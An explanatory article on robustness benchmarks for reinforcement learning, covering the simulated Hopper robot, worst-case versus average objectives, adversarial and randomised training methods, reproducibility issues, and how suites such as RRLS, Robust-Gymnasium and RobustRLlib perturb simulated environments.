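# Robustness Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning

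## What does it mean for a reinforcement learning agent to be robust?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually learns to act in ways that earn higher scores. Engineers use the technique to train controllers for robots, vehicles and power grids. They do much of the training in simulation, where failures cause no damage. Robust reinforcement learning aims to train agents that keep working under conditions the simulation did not contain, such as a slippery floor, a worn motor or a badly calibrated sensor. A robustness benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, and of changes to those tasks, on which researchers can compare training methods.

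### One robot as a decision problem

Much of this research uses the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that moves in two dimensions. Three hinges connect its torso, thigh, lower leg and foot. It runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, in the documentation for the Gymnasium software library, gives the specification.

The state is the position and velocity of the robot's parts at one instant. The agent receives it as eleven numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the three joint angles, and six velocities. An action is a set of three torques, one per hinge, each between −1 and 1. The agent picks a new action every 0.008 seconds of simulated time and gets a reward after each one. The reward is a fixed bonus for staying upright, plus a term for forward speed, minus a tiny penalty for large torques (0.003 per step with all three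 motors at full power). An episode ends when the Hopper falls or after 1,000 steps (eight seconds).

A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action, nowadays almost always a neural network. The return is the total reward over an episode. Most papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the quantity to maximise is

J(π, P) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

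Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁, … are the successive rewards, and P is the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The formula uses an expected value because the starting position is slightly random and many policies choose their actions partly at random.

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a transition rule P and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The Hopper's eleven state numbers don't include friction or body mass, which are part of P. In ordinary training P never changes, so training fits the policy to one floor and one body. On ice, the same eleven numbers and the same torques lead to a different next state, but a single observation doesn't reveal that the floor has changed.

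### The gap between simulator and machine

No simulator reproduces P exactly. A policy may hop well in MuJoCo by exploiting errors in the physics model, then lose much of its return on a physical robot, a loss known as the sim-to-real gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), uses "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments and "performance gap" for the resulting difference in return, |J(π, simulator) − J(π, real world)|. A small performance gap is useful only if the return is also high, since a Hopper that falls over immediately in both environments has a gap of zero. The survey's basic argument for robust training is that a perfect simulator is neither possible nor necessary, because a policy that tolerates the mismatch will transfer anyway.

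The mismatch has several causes, which enter at different points of the loop between agent and environment. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes them as "disruptors" attached to a nominal environment, the unperturbed task with its default physics, sensors and actuators. A noisy sensor gives the policy an altered version, D(s), of the true state s. With a faulty actuator, the policy chooses the torques a, but the joints receive different ones. With changed physics, the state and action both arrive intact, but the transition rule differs from the nominal one.

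Sensors, motors and ground contact are more complicated on real hardware than in the usual simulation. Simulators often model sensor noise as independent Gaussian error of fixed size, whereas Aljalbout and colleagues describe real noise as correlated over time and dependent on temperature, lighting and motion. Simulated motors usually deliver the commanded torque instantly, but real motors lag, have dead zones around zero, and weaken as the battery voltage drops. Contact between foot and floor is even harder to simulate because materials deform and friction varies with sliding speed.

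Sensor errors and changes in dynamics also affect a robot differently. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out that a false reading matters only if it changes the action. Changed friction, by contrast, moves the robot's foot differently even when the policy issues the right torques. An actuator fault also affects the body directly, so Schott and colleagues count altered actions as a change to the dynamics.

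The borders between types of disturbance are partly a matter of convention, and some methods rely on that. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017) treats high friction as an extra force at the point of contact, directed against the motion. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) likewise treats extra weight as an opponent pushing the robot the wrong way. If these equivalences hold well enough, an agent trained against pushes should also cope with weights it never encountered in training, but how well they hold has to be tested.

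### Worst case or average

A claim that an agent is robust should specify which changes it is robust to. The uncertainty set is the range of environments over which the agent is supposed to perform well. In the simplest Hopper version in *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), this set is an interval of floor friction from 0.1 to 3.0, with a nominal value of 1.0. Harder versions add ranges for the mass of the torso and then of the thigh, so the set becomes a rectangle and then a box.

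People choose these ranges by hand, and the choices can be odd. The Hopper's nominal torso mass is 3.53, but the range stops at 3.0, so a test grid over that range never includes the robot at its normal weight.

Given a set U, there are two main ways to say what a good policy is. The max-min objective picks the policy whose worst result is best:

maximise over π: the minimum of J(π, P) over all P in U

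The average objective picks the policy with the best mean result:

maximise over π: the mean of J(π, P) over P drawn from U

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the first as the classical definition of a robust Markov decision process, which goes back to 2005 work in operations research. The second also needs a probability distribution over U. Researchers commonly use the uniform distribution, under which every friction value in the interval is equally likely.

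A hypothetical example shows how the two can differ. Suppose the set contains three friction values and training has produced two Hopper policies. Policy A takes long, fast hops, and policy B shuffles.

| Friction | Return of A | Return of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (icy) | 600 | 1,500 |
| 1.0 (nominal) | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| 3.0 (sticky) | 2,700 | 1,650 |
| Minimum | 600 | 1,500 |
| Average | 2,100 | 1,650 |

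The max-min objective selects B and the average objective selects A. Either choice can be right, depending on how often the robot will meet ice and how bad a fall is. If the icy floor has more than about 56% of the probability and the other floors split the rest evenly, the average objective also selects B. The max-min objective ignores probabilities but is very sensitive to which extreme conditions the set includes. Without the icy floor, it would select A, whose minimum would be 2,700 compared with 1,650 for B.

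Researchers disagree about whether to optimize average or worst-case (max-min) performance. Pinto and colleagues object that optimizing the average assumes a known distribution, and that many policies trained this way are likely to fail once the environment changes. The usual objection to max-min is that it makes policies too cautious. Schott and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the uncertainty set grows without limit, so the policy has to do equally well in every conceivable environment and ends up choosing its actions uniformly at random. A sensible max-min result therefore requires a sensible uncertainty set, and the result applies to a real robot only if that robot's physics falls within the set.

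The trade-off appears with trained Hoppers as well as invented ones. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, trained some policies to maximize worst-case return and others to maximize average return, then ran them on 1,000 combinations of friction, torso mass and thigh mass. The policies trained for the worst case had a worst-case return of 284, against 210 for the others, but they had a much larger loss in mean return over all combinations, with 850 against 1,500.

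Training for the worst case does not guarantee the best worst-case result, either. On another task, Small Hopper, training for the average produced both a better average and a better worst case (3,420 against 2,880). Tanabe and colleagues suggest this is because the worst case is a less stable target for optimisation than the mean.

The max-min objective also leaves open when the worst environment is chosen. It can stay fixed for a whole episode, or an imagined opponent can choose a new one at every step. Tanabe and colleagues assume it stays fixed. Their example is a single controller for mass-produced robot arms, which differ slightly from each other but don't change while they work. Choosing at every step is harsher, since the torso could be heavy on landing and light on take-off. The two versions give the same answer under an assumption called rectangularity, which lets the opponent choose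 the physics separately for every state and action. Physical parameters usually violate this assumption, because a robot's mass is the same in every state. In Tanabe and colleagues' experiments, a method built for the step-by-step opponent was too cautious and scored lower.

### Robustness, adaptation and new tasks

Robustness tests freeze the policy, so the agent has to cope with a changed environment without updating its network's weights. Zouitine and colleagues make this part of their definition of robustness, which requires an agent to maintain performance without further training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a factory that replaces a robot arm with one of slightly different specifications. A robust controller can run the new arm without being retrained.

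Adaptation means that learning continues. The factory could let the controller practise on the new arm and update its weights, as in transfer learning. With enough practice, this may well beat a frozen policy, but it takes time on the real machine and exposes it to the controller's mistakes during training. Policies with memory fall between robustness and adaptation. Their weights are frozen, but a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, can detect from the last few hops that the floor is slippery and change its gait. This still counts as robustness under Zouitine and colleagues' definition because nothing is retrained.

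Generalisation to new tasks is different from robustness. A Hopper that must now hop backwards has a new reward function, and tolerance to changes in friction will not help it. Researchers use "generalisation" loosely, though. Pinto and colleagues say that a walking robot "generalizes" from carpet to ice, which we would call robustness to a change in dynamics. Mankowitz and colleagues trained on three versions of each task and tested on three others, for instance with different lengths of a pole that the agent had to balance. The goal stayed the same, so this is also a test of robustness, and a stricter one than testing on the training values.

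### The training methods that recur

Three standard algorithms serve as base learners, the foundations on which people build robust methods. None of them sets out to handle changed environments.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) improves the policy in small steps, using new experience collected with the current version. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced its main technique, a clipped objective that removes the incentive to change an action's probability too much in one update.

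SAC (soft actor-critic) trains an actor, which is the policy, and critics, which estimate an action's expected return. It reuses old experience. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) explains that SAC also rewards the actor for keeping its choices random, which encourages exploration. That randomness may also make the agent more robust. Schott and colleagues cite a proof that maximising entropy, a measure of that randomness, already solves a certain class of robust problems, so SAC is not a wholly neutral baseline.

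TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) also reuses old experience, but its actor maps each state to a single action. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) focuses on the tendency of critics to overestimate returns. TD3 counters this by training two critics, using the lower of their estimates, and updating the actor less often than the critics.

The simplest robust method is domain randomisation. It draws friction, mass or other parameters at random from set ranges at the start of each training episode, then trains the base learner as usual. If the draws are uniform, this amounts to training for the average objective.

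Four further methods train against an adversary and so aim at the minimum.

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), from Pinto and colleagues, trains a second agent to push the robot. For the Hopper, this agent applies a two-dimensional force to the foot, and its reward is the negative of the Hopper's. The two agents take turns learning, each staying fixed while the other learns.

In the noisy action robust Markov decision process (NR-MDP), from Tessler and colleagues, the adversary alters the agent's actions. If the agent chooses a and the adversary chooses ā, the robot executes (1 − α)a + αā. For example, at α = 0.1, if the agent chooses a torque of 0.5 and the adversary chooses −1, the robot applies 0.35.

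Tanabe and colleagues used M2TD3 (max-min TD3) to train the Hoppers that they optimized for worst-case performance. Its critic takes the physical parameters as an extra input, so the algorithm can search for the worst friction and mass while it improves the policy. It tracks several candidates for the worst case at once.

ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) trains an adversary to falsify the agent's observations within a fixed limit, without changing the robot or its physics. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) describes training the agent and the adversary in turns, as in RARL.

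Turn-taking can make training unstable. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that RARL's adversary can learn faster than the agent and push it too violently. Tanabe and colleagues show that instability can arise even on a simple function. One player chooses x to maximise y² − x² + cxy, and the other chooses y to minimise it. The solution is x = y = 0. But if each player in turn jumps to its best reply, x becomes cy/2 and y becomes −cx/2, and for any c above 2 both values move ever further from zero.

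A method's name also doesn't specify its base learner, so two scores reported for "RARL" may come from rather different algorithms. Pinto and colleagues built RARL on TRPO, a forerunner of PPO. Tanabe and colleagues rebuilt it on DDPG, the forerunner of TD3, for their main comparison. Zouitine and colleagues used TD3, and Chen and colleagues list it under PPO and TRPO.

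## Why do robustness claims need a standard test?

Until recently, researchers who proposed a robust training method usually also chose the conditions for testing it. Mankowitz and colleagues chose the training and test versions of all nine of their tasks by hand and described manual selection as common practice. They defended it by arguing that practitioners often know a system well enough to choose sensible values.

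This is reasonable for an engineer with a particular machine. If a factory's robot arms differ in length by up to 5%, then 5% is the range to test. But a paper about a general-purpose training method has no particular machine to determine the range, and different authors chose very different tests. Pinto and colleagues, who introduced RARL, varied the mass and friction of a few MuJoCo robots. The papers on state adversaries, including the one that introduced ATLA, instead falsified the agent's observations, each on its own small set of tasks.

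The baselines differed too. *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022), describes one adversarial method that beat standard TRPO. Another beat DQN, an algorithm for tasks with a fixed set of actions, and a third beat Q-learning and SARSA, two much older algorithms. Each method improved on its starting point, but we can't determine from these results which is the most robust, because the comparisons share no baseline.

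The lack of a standard test also makes results harder to replicate. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) write in *RoAd-RL* that most studies of attacks on reinforcement learning agents rely on custom code tied to one environment and one algorithm. The studies also differ in attack settings, perturbation budgets (the largest change an attacker may make), metrics and reporting. Anyone who wants to check a result has to rebuild the test first, and if the new result differs, the cause could be either the method or the rebuilt test.

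A test can also end up fitted to the method. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as its baseline, so luck decides which one wins on each test condition. If an author tries twenty independent conditions, the new method has a more than 99.9% chance of winning on at least three. A paper that reports only those three will look convincing. This can happen without dishonesty, since authors routinely drop conditions during development that seem too easy, too hard or uninteresting. Gu and colleagues warn that one-off test environments "can be narrow or over-fitted to the proposed algorithms", though they don't quantify the risk. A fixed list of conditions that everyone has to report in full would remove most of the freedom to choose.

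### Random seeds and code

Two results can be hard to compare even when the test conditions are identical. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) studied how much the outcome of training depends on details that papers often leave out. They trained four algorithms, including PPO, TRPO and DDPG, on standard tasks such as Hopper, and varied the codebase, network size, reward scaling and random seed. The seed starts the random number generator, so it affects things such as the network's initial weights and the actions the agent happens to try.

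In their best-known experiment, as Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) describe it in *How Many Random Seeds?*, they ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so a misleading split isn't hard to find. But a researcher who trains each method with five seeds gets only one group per method and can't tell whether it was a lucky one. Using five seeds is common in this field, and Mankowitz and colleagues did so too.

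Results also depend on how an algorithm is implemented. According to *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Henderson and colleagues found that different implementations of the same algorithm could perform drastically differently. Robust methods are probably more exposed to this than ordinary ones, because in many of them the adversary is a second network with its own learning rate, update schedule and limits. If such a method beats plain PPO, the reason may be the adversary or more careful tuning.

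Henderson and colleagues recommend running many trials with different seeds and fully reporting hyperparameters, implementation details and evaluation methods. A standard test can help with evaluation, but it doesn't address training unless it also comes with shared implementations and a rule on the number of training runs.

### The call for benchmarks and the model from image classification

By 2022, the lack of a common test was a recognised problem. Moos and colleagues ended their survey with a list of open issues, including the lack of a coherent baseline for comparing robust methods with each other. Most papers compared a robust method with a non-robust one instead. They also found no consistent measure of robustness. Recent experiments mostly varied a few physical parameters, whereas real systems rarely change in just one respect. Moos and colleagues asked for a set of benchmark tasks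 and for existing methods to be tested on it.

Image classification already had a standard robustness test. An attacker can make a neural network mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers proposed many defences, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard for them. It tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, so the scores are comparable. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark of its kind, and Mohan and colleagues cite it as an example for reinforcement learning to follow.

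A benchmark for robust reinforcement learning requires many more design choices than a leaderboard for image classifiers, so its builders have much more to disagree about. A classifier gives one answer per image, and the answer is right or wrong. A Hopper agent makes hundreds of decisions in a row, disturbances can enter at several points, and its return can't be compared directly with returns on other tasks.

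### The suites from 2020 to 2026

The earliest suite, the Real-World RL suite, is older than the survey. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) released it in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. It adds disturbances to an existing set of simulated control tasks. Three of these researchers had also worked on the 2019 paper with the hand-picked test conditions.

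The suite grew out of a list of nine obstacles to practical use in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Two are disturbances in the sense used here: delays in sensors, actuators or rewards, and systems that the agent observes only partly or that change over time. The other seven are broader: learning from few samples, handling many state and action dimensions, respecting safety constraints, coping with conflicting or badly specified rewards, choosing actions quickly, learning from fixed logs, and explaining decisions to operators. The suite implements all of them except explanation.

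Its most striking result comes from combining disturbances. The Easy setting delays actions and observations by three steps and rewards by ten. It also adds modest noise to actions and observations, makes sensors occasionally stick or drop out for one step, varies a physical parameter slightly, and pads the state with ten extra numbers. With any one of these alone, the algorithms still came close to their best performance. Medium and Hard turn everything up, to delays of nine steps and ten times the noise on Hard. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two strong algorithms on four tasks, with five seeds each. One of them, an extension of DDPG known as D4PG, had these mean returns:

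| Setting | Cartpole | Walker | Quadruped | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

The other algorithm, DMPO, did even worse on the humanoid: its score fell from 788 to about 1 on Easy. So a test that applies one disturbance at a time can badly overstate how well an agent will handle several at once.

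However, these numbers measure how hard it is to learn under disturbances, not robustness in the sense of the previous section, which is whether a frozen policy still works after a change that was absent from its training. The agents trained and were tested in the same disturbed environment because Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wanted to reflect real systems, which have no separate training copy. The experiment also included no method built for robustness, so it left many of the needs raised in the 2022 survey unmet.

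Zouitine and colleagues cite the survey as their reason for building RRLS, which came out in June 2024. It has six MuJoCo tasks and changes their physics or applies outside forces. They modelled its uncertainty sets on the papers that introduced RARL and M2TD3, which makes new results easier to relate to old ones but also carries over choices that earlier authors made by hand. M2TD3 is among the methods they compare, and they test it on ranges much like those its inventors picked, which may well give it an advantage.

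Lyu, Xu and colleagues (October 2024) introduced *ODRL*, which they call the first benchmark for off-dynamics reinforcement learning. In this setting, an agent learns in a source environment and has to perform in a target environment with different physics, with some experience or recorded data from both. This is closer to adaptation than to robustness, since the agent can learn from the target. They found that no existing method performed best on every type of dynamics shift. Both environments are usually simulations, and the researchers acknowledge that real deployment may be more complicated.

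In 2025, Gu and colleagues introduced Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark of more than sixty tasks drawn from eleven existing collections. Some tasks involve robot arms, dexterous hands or teams of agents, and users can disturb observations, rewards, actions and the environment itself. Gu and colleagues described RRLS as a benchmark focused on environment shifts and argued that no existing benchmark was designed for comprehensive evaluation.

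RoAd-RL, from June 2026, is much narrower. Mohan and colleagues attack the observations of agents in a lunar landing game and a highway driving simulation, and test defences that filter the observations before they reach the policy. Their 115,200 test episodes use only six trained agents, one for each pairing of algorithm and environment, and the three seeds per setting vary only the test. The benchmark therefore doesn't resolve the problem Henderson and colleagues raised, and its results are better evidence about those six agents than about the algorithms that trained them.

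Chen and colleagues released RobustRLlib in October 2026. It focuses more on methods than its predecessors did and includes 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones with a common interface. The team trained each algorithm with five seeds, froze the policies, and ran them on the same grid of conditions. RobustRLlib comes closest to the combination requested in the 2022 survey of a set of tasks and an evaluation of existing methods.

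### What each suite covers

The table below adapts a comparison of the suites from the appendix to RobustRLlib. The second column shows the number of robust methods that each suite's authors evaluated. The third shows how many of four parts of the decision process they disturbed: observations, actions, transitions, and reward or cost. "Scene" means changes in the appearance or meaning of what the agent sees, such as a different colour or a relocated goal.

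| Suite | Robust methods | Parts disturbed | Latency | Scene | Several sources at once | Can add tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-World RL suite (2020) | 0 | 3 of 4 | yes | no | yes | partly |
| RRLS (2024) | 4 | 2 of 4 | no | no | partly | yes |
| ODRL (2024) | 0 | 1 of 4 | no | no | no | no |
| Robust-Gymnasium (2025) | 4 | 4 of 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RoAd-RL (2026) | 0 | 1 of 4 | no | no | no | yes |
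| RobustRLlib (2026) | 17 | 4 of 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Chen and colleagues drew up this comparison, and two of them, Shangding Gu and Laixi Shi, also led Robust-Gymnasium. Chen and colleagues' own suite has the best entry in every column, and Robust-Gymnasium comes next overall. The entries may be accurate, but the result depends heavily on the choice of columns. Mohan and colleagues published a comparison with columns such as command-line use and easy installation, and RoAd-RL has a tick in all of them. Only RoAd-RL appears in both comparisons.

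A disturbance counts in the table only if the authors reported results with it, so "no" can mean that the software allows the disturbance but nobody tried it. A suite with a zero in the second column may still have tested other methods. ODRL includes many algorithms for transferring between environments, and RoAd-RL includes seven defences, but Chen and colleagues don't count these as robust training methods. The table leaves out the number of tasks, the number of training seeds and any testing on physical robots.

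### The case against a standard

Researchers may tune their methods to the suite. The RRLS ranges are public, so anyone using domain randomisation can train on exactly the friction values that will appear in the test. A high score would then show that a policy works inside that range, but not whether it works just outside it. One-off tests have the same limitation, since the same researcher chooses both the training and test ranges. A shared suite at least makes the problem easier to catch, because other people can run the same policy on values slightly beyond the published ones.

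Image classification researchers had a related argument about adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defence. A fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness that an adaptive attack would find. Croce and colleagues thank their reviewers for making the discussion of standardised and adaptive attacks more balanced, so the issue was evidently contentious there too. It seems sensible to treat a standard test as a minimum, and for researchers to also try to break their own method in ways that suit it.

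Another objection is that people will neglect whatever the suite omits. RobustBench, for example, lists only robust models, so its users couldn't see how much ordinary accuracy those models had lost. *VanillaBench* added the missing reference models almost six years later and found that the accuracy gap was still substantial, especially on harder datasets.

Latency is a similar case in reinforcement learning. The Real-World RL suite included delays in 2020, but according to the table, none of the next four suites evaluated them. When Chen and colleagues reintroduced delays, the Hopper's score fell by about two-thirds. Users of modular suites are free to add a missing disturbance at any time, but it took six years for a later suite to add delays, even though they were a well-known problem.

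The most serious objection at present seems to be that rival standards keep multiplying. Five suites appeared between June 2024 and October 2026, and several of the papers introducing them gave the lack of a standard as their justification. If each new method paper uses a different suite, methods are hardly easier to compare than before. The usual reply is that the suites complement each other, and to some extent they do. RoAd-RL covers attacks on observations, for example, and ODRL covers transfer. But Robust-Gymnasium also covers disturbed observations, including adversarial ones, and RobustRLlib overlaps with nearly everything before it.

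It is hard to say how many method papers from 2025 and 2026 use any of these suites, but the available signs suggest that adoption is low. Mohan and colleagues write that adversarial reinforcement learning lacks a widely adopted framework, and none of their 26 references is to the Real-World RL suite, RRLS, ODRL or Robust-Gymnasium. Four months later, Chen and colleagues still described robust methods as "typically evaluated in distinct environments and shift scenarios". The clearest examples of reuse come from people who build suites. Chen and colleagues kept Robust-Gymnasium's interface for random disturbances, and Gu and colleagues credit RRLS for one of their default noise options. Both Mohan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues were presenting a new suite and had a reason to criticize existing ones, so a count of recent method papers by the suite they used would be better evidence.

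## How is a modular perturbation suite built?

RRLS, Robust-Gymnasium and RobustRLlib take existing tasks and insert code between the task and the agent. This works because the tasks share the interface of the Gymnasium library. A training program calls `reset` to start an episode, then repeatedly calls `step` with an action. Each call to `step` runs the simulator for one control step and returns the new observation, the reward and a flag for whether the episode has ended. The inserted code, called a wrapper, has the same two functions. It passes each call on to the task but can change the inputs or outputs. "Modular" means that tasks and perturbations are separate, so a researcher can apply the same sensor noise to a Hopper or a robot arm without rewriting the task or the noise.

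### The Disrupted-MDP

Gu and colleagues organise Robust-Gymnasium around what they call a Disrupted-MDP, an ordinary Markov decision process with three disruptors. One control step goes like this:

1. The environment produces the true state sₜ and reward rₜ.
2. The observation disruptor turns them into s̃ₜ = Dₛ(sₜ) and r̃ₜ = Dᵣ(rₜ), which go to the agent.
3. The agent chooses an action from what it received, aₜ ~ π(· | s̃ₜ).
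4. The action disruptor alters the command, ãₜ = Dₐ(aₜ).
5. The environment disruptor sets the transition rule P and the reward function r, which may differ from the nominal P⁰ and r⁰. The environment then moves to sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, ãₜ) and computes the next reward, r(sₜ, ãₜ).

The agent acts on s̃ₜ, but the physics continues from sₜ. The objective is to maximise the expected sum of r(sₜ, ãₜ), the rewards before Dᵣ alters them.

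Action noise can lower the score even if the robot moves just as well, because the reward depends on the altered command. The *Disruptor Modules* page of Robust-Gymnasium's documentation gives the code for Ant, a four-legged robot with eight joints. The code adds noise to the commands, then subtracts 0.5 times the sum of the squared noisy commands from the reward. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore lowers the reward by an average of 0.04 points per step, or 40 points over 1,000 steps. The effect is negligible for Hopper, whose penalty has a weight 500 times smaller.

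### Modes and frequencies

A mode is the way a disruptor produces its change. Gu and colleagues list four:

| Mode | Disruptors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random disturbance | all | Gaussian or uniform noise on a reading |
| Adversarial disturbance | all | an algorithm picks a harmful false state within set limits |
| Internal dynamic shift | environment | the robot's torso grows from 0.3 to 0.5 |
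| External disturbance | environment | wind, or a second robot arm that gets in the way |

The documentation lists "set arbitrarily" and "semantic domain shift" (a new goal, for example) in place of the last two modes, and it allows adversaries only for observations and actions. The name of a mode is therefore ambiguous, so a paper that uses the suite should describe its perturbations in full.

Users also choose whether a disruptor acts at every step, once per episode, at fixed intervals or at random times. In Robust-Gymnasium's *Quick Start*, one setting selects the source, another the type of noise, and a third the number of steps between disturbances. The program passes these settings along with the action in every call to `step`. The example adds Gaussian noise to the state every 500 steps, so a full 1,000-step episode contains two false readings.

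The Ant code's step counter doesn't return to zero when a new episode starts. With an interval of 500, an agent that always falls after 300 steps would get no false readings in its first and third episodes and one each in its second and fourth. The source setting also holds only one value, so the code can't disturb observations and actions together. Gu and colleagues list such combinations among the suite's features, but a user who starts from this example has to add them.

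Physics can also vary on a schedule. For Ant, Gu and colleagues set gravity to 14.715 + 4.905 sin(0.5i), so it varies between normal gravity (9.81 m/s²) and twice that. The variable's name in their code suggests that i counts episodes, but they define it in the text as the training step number. If i counts episodes, a full cycle takes about 12.6 episodes, and gravity is constant within each. If it counts steps, a cycle takes about 0.6 seconds, and gravity doubles and returns to normal many times in one episode.

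### Perturbing in training or only in the test

Gu and colleagues distinguish "in-training" evaluation, in which the disruptor is active during both training and testing, from "post-training" evaluation, in which it is active only during testing.

In-training evaluation, which the Real-World RL suite also used, lets the agent learn to compensate for a perturbation. For example, a Hopper agent trained with a one-step delay can learn to send each command 8 milliseconds early. It cannot learn this if the delay first appears in the test, so only the post-training setting tests robustness.

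Chen and colleagues apply perturbations only at test time by default in RobustRLlib, but some methods may still have trained in conditions closer to those of the test. Their version of SAC with domain randomisation trains the Hopper with gravity between 0.9 and 1.1 times nominal, while plain SAC trains only at 1.0. A test at 0.9 is therefore within the training range of the randomised version only, and a test at 0.8 is outside the range of both.

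### The simpler mechanism in RRLS

Zouitine and colleagues add just two functions to the Gymnasium interface. `get_params` reads physical parameters, such as floor friction or torso mass, from the running simulator, and `set_params` writes new ones. To test a policy at low friction, a researcher sets the friction once and runs an episode. The suite also has wrappers for training robust methods.

The DomainRandomization wrapper draws parameters uniformly from the uncertainty set unless the user supplies another rule. The Adversarial wrapper, the kind RARL needs, turns the task into a two-player game. It extends the action so that each call to `step` includes both the agent's torques and an adversary's choice of parameters or forces within the allowed range.

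The ProbabilisticActionRobust wrapper is for NR-MDP. In RRLS, Zouitine and colleagues mix the agent's action a and the adversary's action ā as αa + (1 − α)ā, whereas Tessler and colleagues multiply the adversary's action by α. With α = 0.1, an agent's torque of 0.5 and an adversary's torque of −1 give −0.85 under the RRLS formula and 0.35 under Tessler and colleagues' formula. Anyone who copies a value of α from one paper to the other should check which action it multiplies.

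RRLS changes the physics more directly than Robust-Gymnasium does, because its `set_params` puts new values straight into the running simulation. Robust-Gymnasium's *Environment Disruptor* has a function that writes random joint damping and friction into the robot's model file at every step. MuJoCo reads that file when it builds the simulation, so an edit has no effect until the program reloads the file. The function doesn't reload it, so a user would be wise to check that the physics changes.

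### RobustRLlib's specification

Chen and colleagues describe each perturbation with seven fields. The source is the place where the change enters, and the factor is the specific quantity that changes. The mode and magnitude give the type and size of the change. The resampling rule determines how often to draw a new value, an optional schedule varies the size over time, and a seed makes the random draws repeatable. Here are three Hopper perturbations in this form:

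| Field | Weak gravity | Noisy sensors | Late commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | dynamics | observation | latency |
| Factor | gravity | all 11 readings | action |
| Mode | parametric (scale) | stochastic (Gaussian) | parametric (buffer) |
| Magnitude | × 0.8 | standard deviation 0.10 | 1 control step |
| Resampling | fixed | every step | fixed |
| Schedule | none | none | none |
| Seed | no effect | any integer | no effect |

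Each mode has a set of operators, the functions that carry out the change. Stochastic operators draw random values, and parametric ones apply a specified value. Adversarial operators use the current state to calculate a harmful change within a limit. For example, an operator for actions subtracts a bounded amount from the command the agent just chose.

Schedules change the environment during an episode. One steadily weakens the Hopper's motors from full strength to 80% over 1,000 steps. A Hopper that falls at step 200 never has motors weaker than 96%, so an agent that falls early gets a milder test. Another schedule cycles motor strength between 80% and 120% every 500 steps. The suite also has an operator for pushes, which Chen and colleagues use to apply 60 newtons to the torso in a random direction for 12 of every 250 steps.

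Several specifications can run together as an ordered list, each with its own stream of random numbers. Adding random action noise to a test therefore leaves the sequence of sensor errors unchanged. This makes it easier to compare a single perturbation with a combination, because a difference in score is less likely to be due to chance.

### Delays and changes to the scene

RobustRLlib has separate operators for late observations, late actions and irregular control steps.

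To simulate a delayed observation, the suite stores timestamped readings and interpolates between them. If the delay is 2 milliseconds and readings are 8 milliseconds apart, the agent receives values three-quarters of the way from the previous reading to the current one. A buffer that counted only whole steps would round this delay down to zero. If the delay extends to before the episode began, the agent receives the first reading.

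The suite delays actions with a buffer of whole steps. The robot executes the command from δ steps earlier, or the episode's first command if fewer than δ steps have passed. With a delay of one step, the first command runs twice and each later one runs a step late.

The suite makes control steps irregular to imitate a computer that sometimes takes too long. It adds a random extra time to each step and rounds the total to a whole number of simulator substeps. The Hopper's control step normally lasts 8 milliseconds, or four substeps of 2 milliseconds each. Adding 3.5 milliseconds brings the step to 11.5 milliseconds, which rounds to six substeps, so the motors hold one command for 12 milliseconds.

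Delays with the same label can differ in length. The observation delay labelled 8 milliseconds varies randomly between 4 and 8 milliseconds, while the action delay with that label is always 8. A lower score under the action delay could therefore be due partly to its longer average length.

Semantic operators change the scene, such as by altering colour, brightness or blur, swapping named objects, or moving a goal. A colour change affects only what the agent observes, but moving a goal also changes which behaviour earns a reward. In Pusher, where a robot arm pushes an object to a target, Chen and colleagues move the target by 0.25 metres, which is close to giving the agent a new task.

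### Carrying a specification to another simulator

The specification doesn't depend on MuJoCo. To use it with another simulator, a programmer writes an adapter that translates fields such as "gravity, × 0.8" into that simulator's commands. Chen and colleagues wrote one for Isaac Lab, which runs many copies of a robot in parallel on graphics processors, and another for a robot policy that takes camera images and language instructions.

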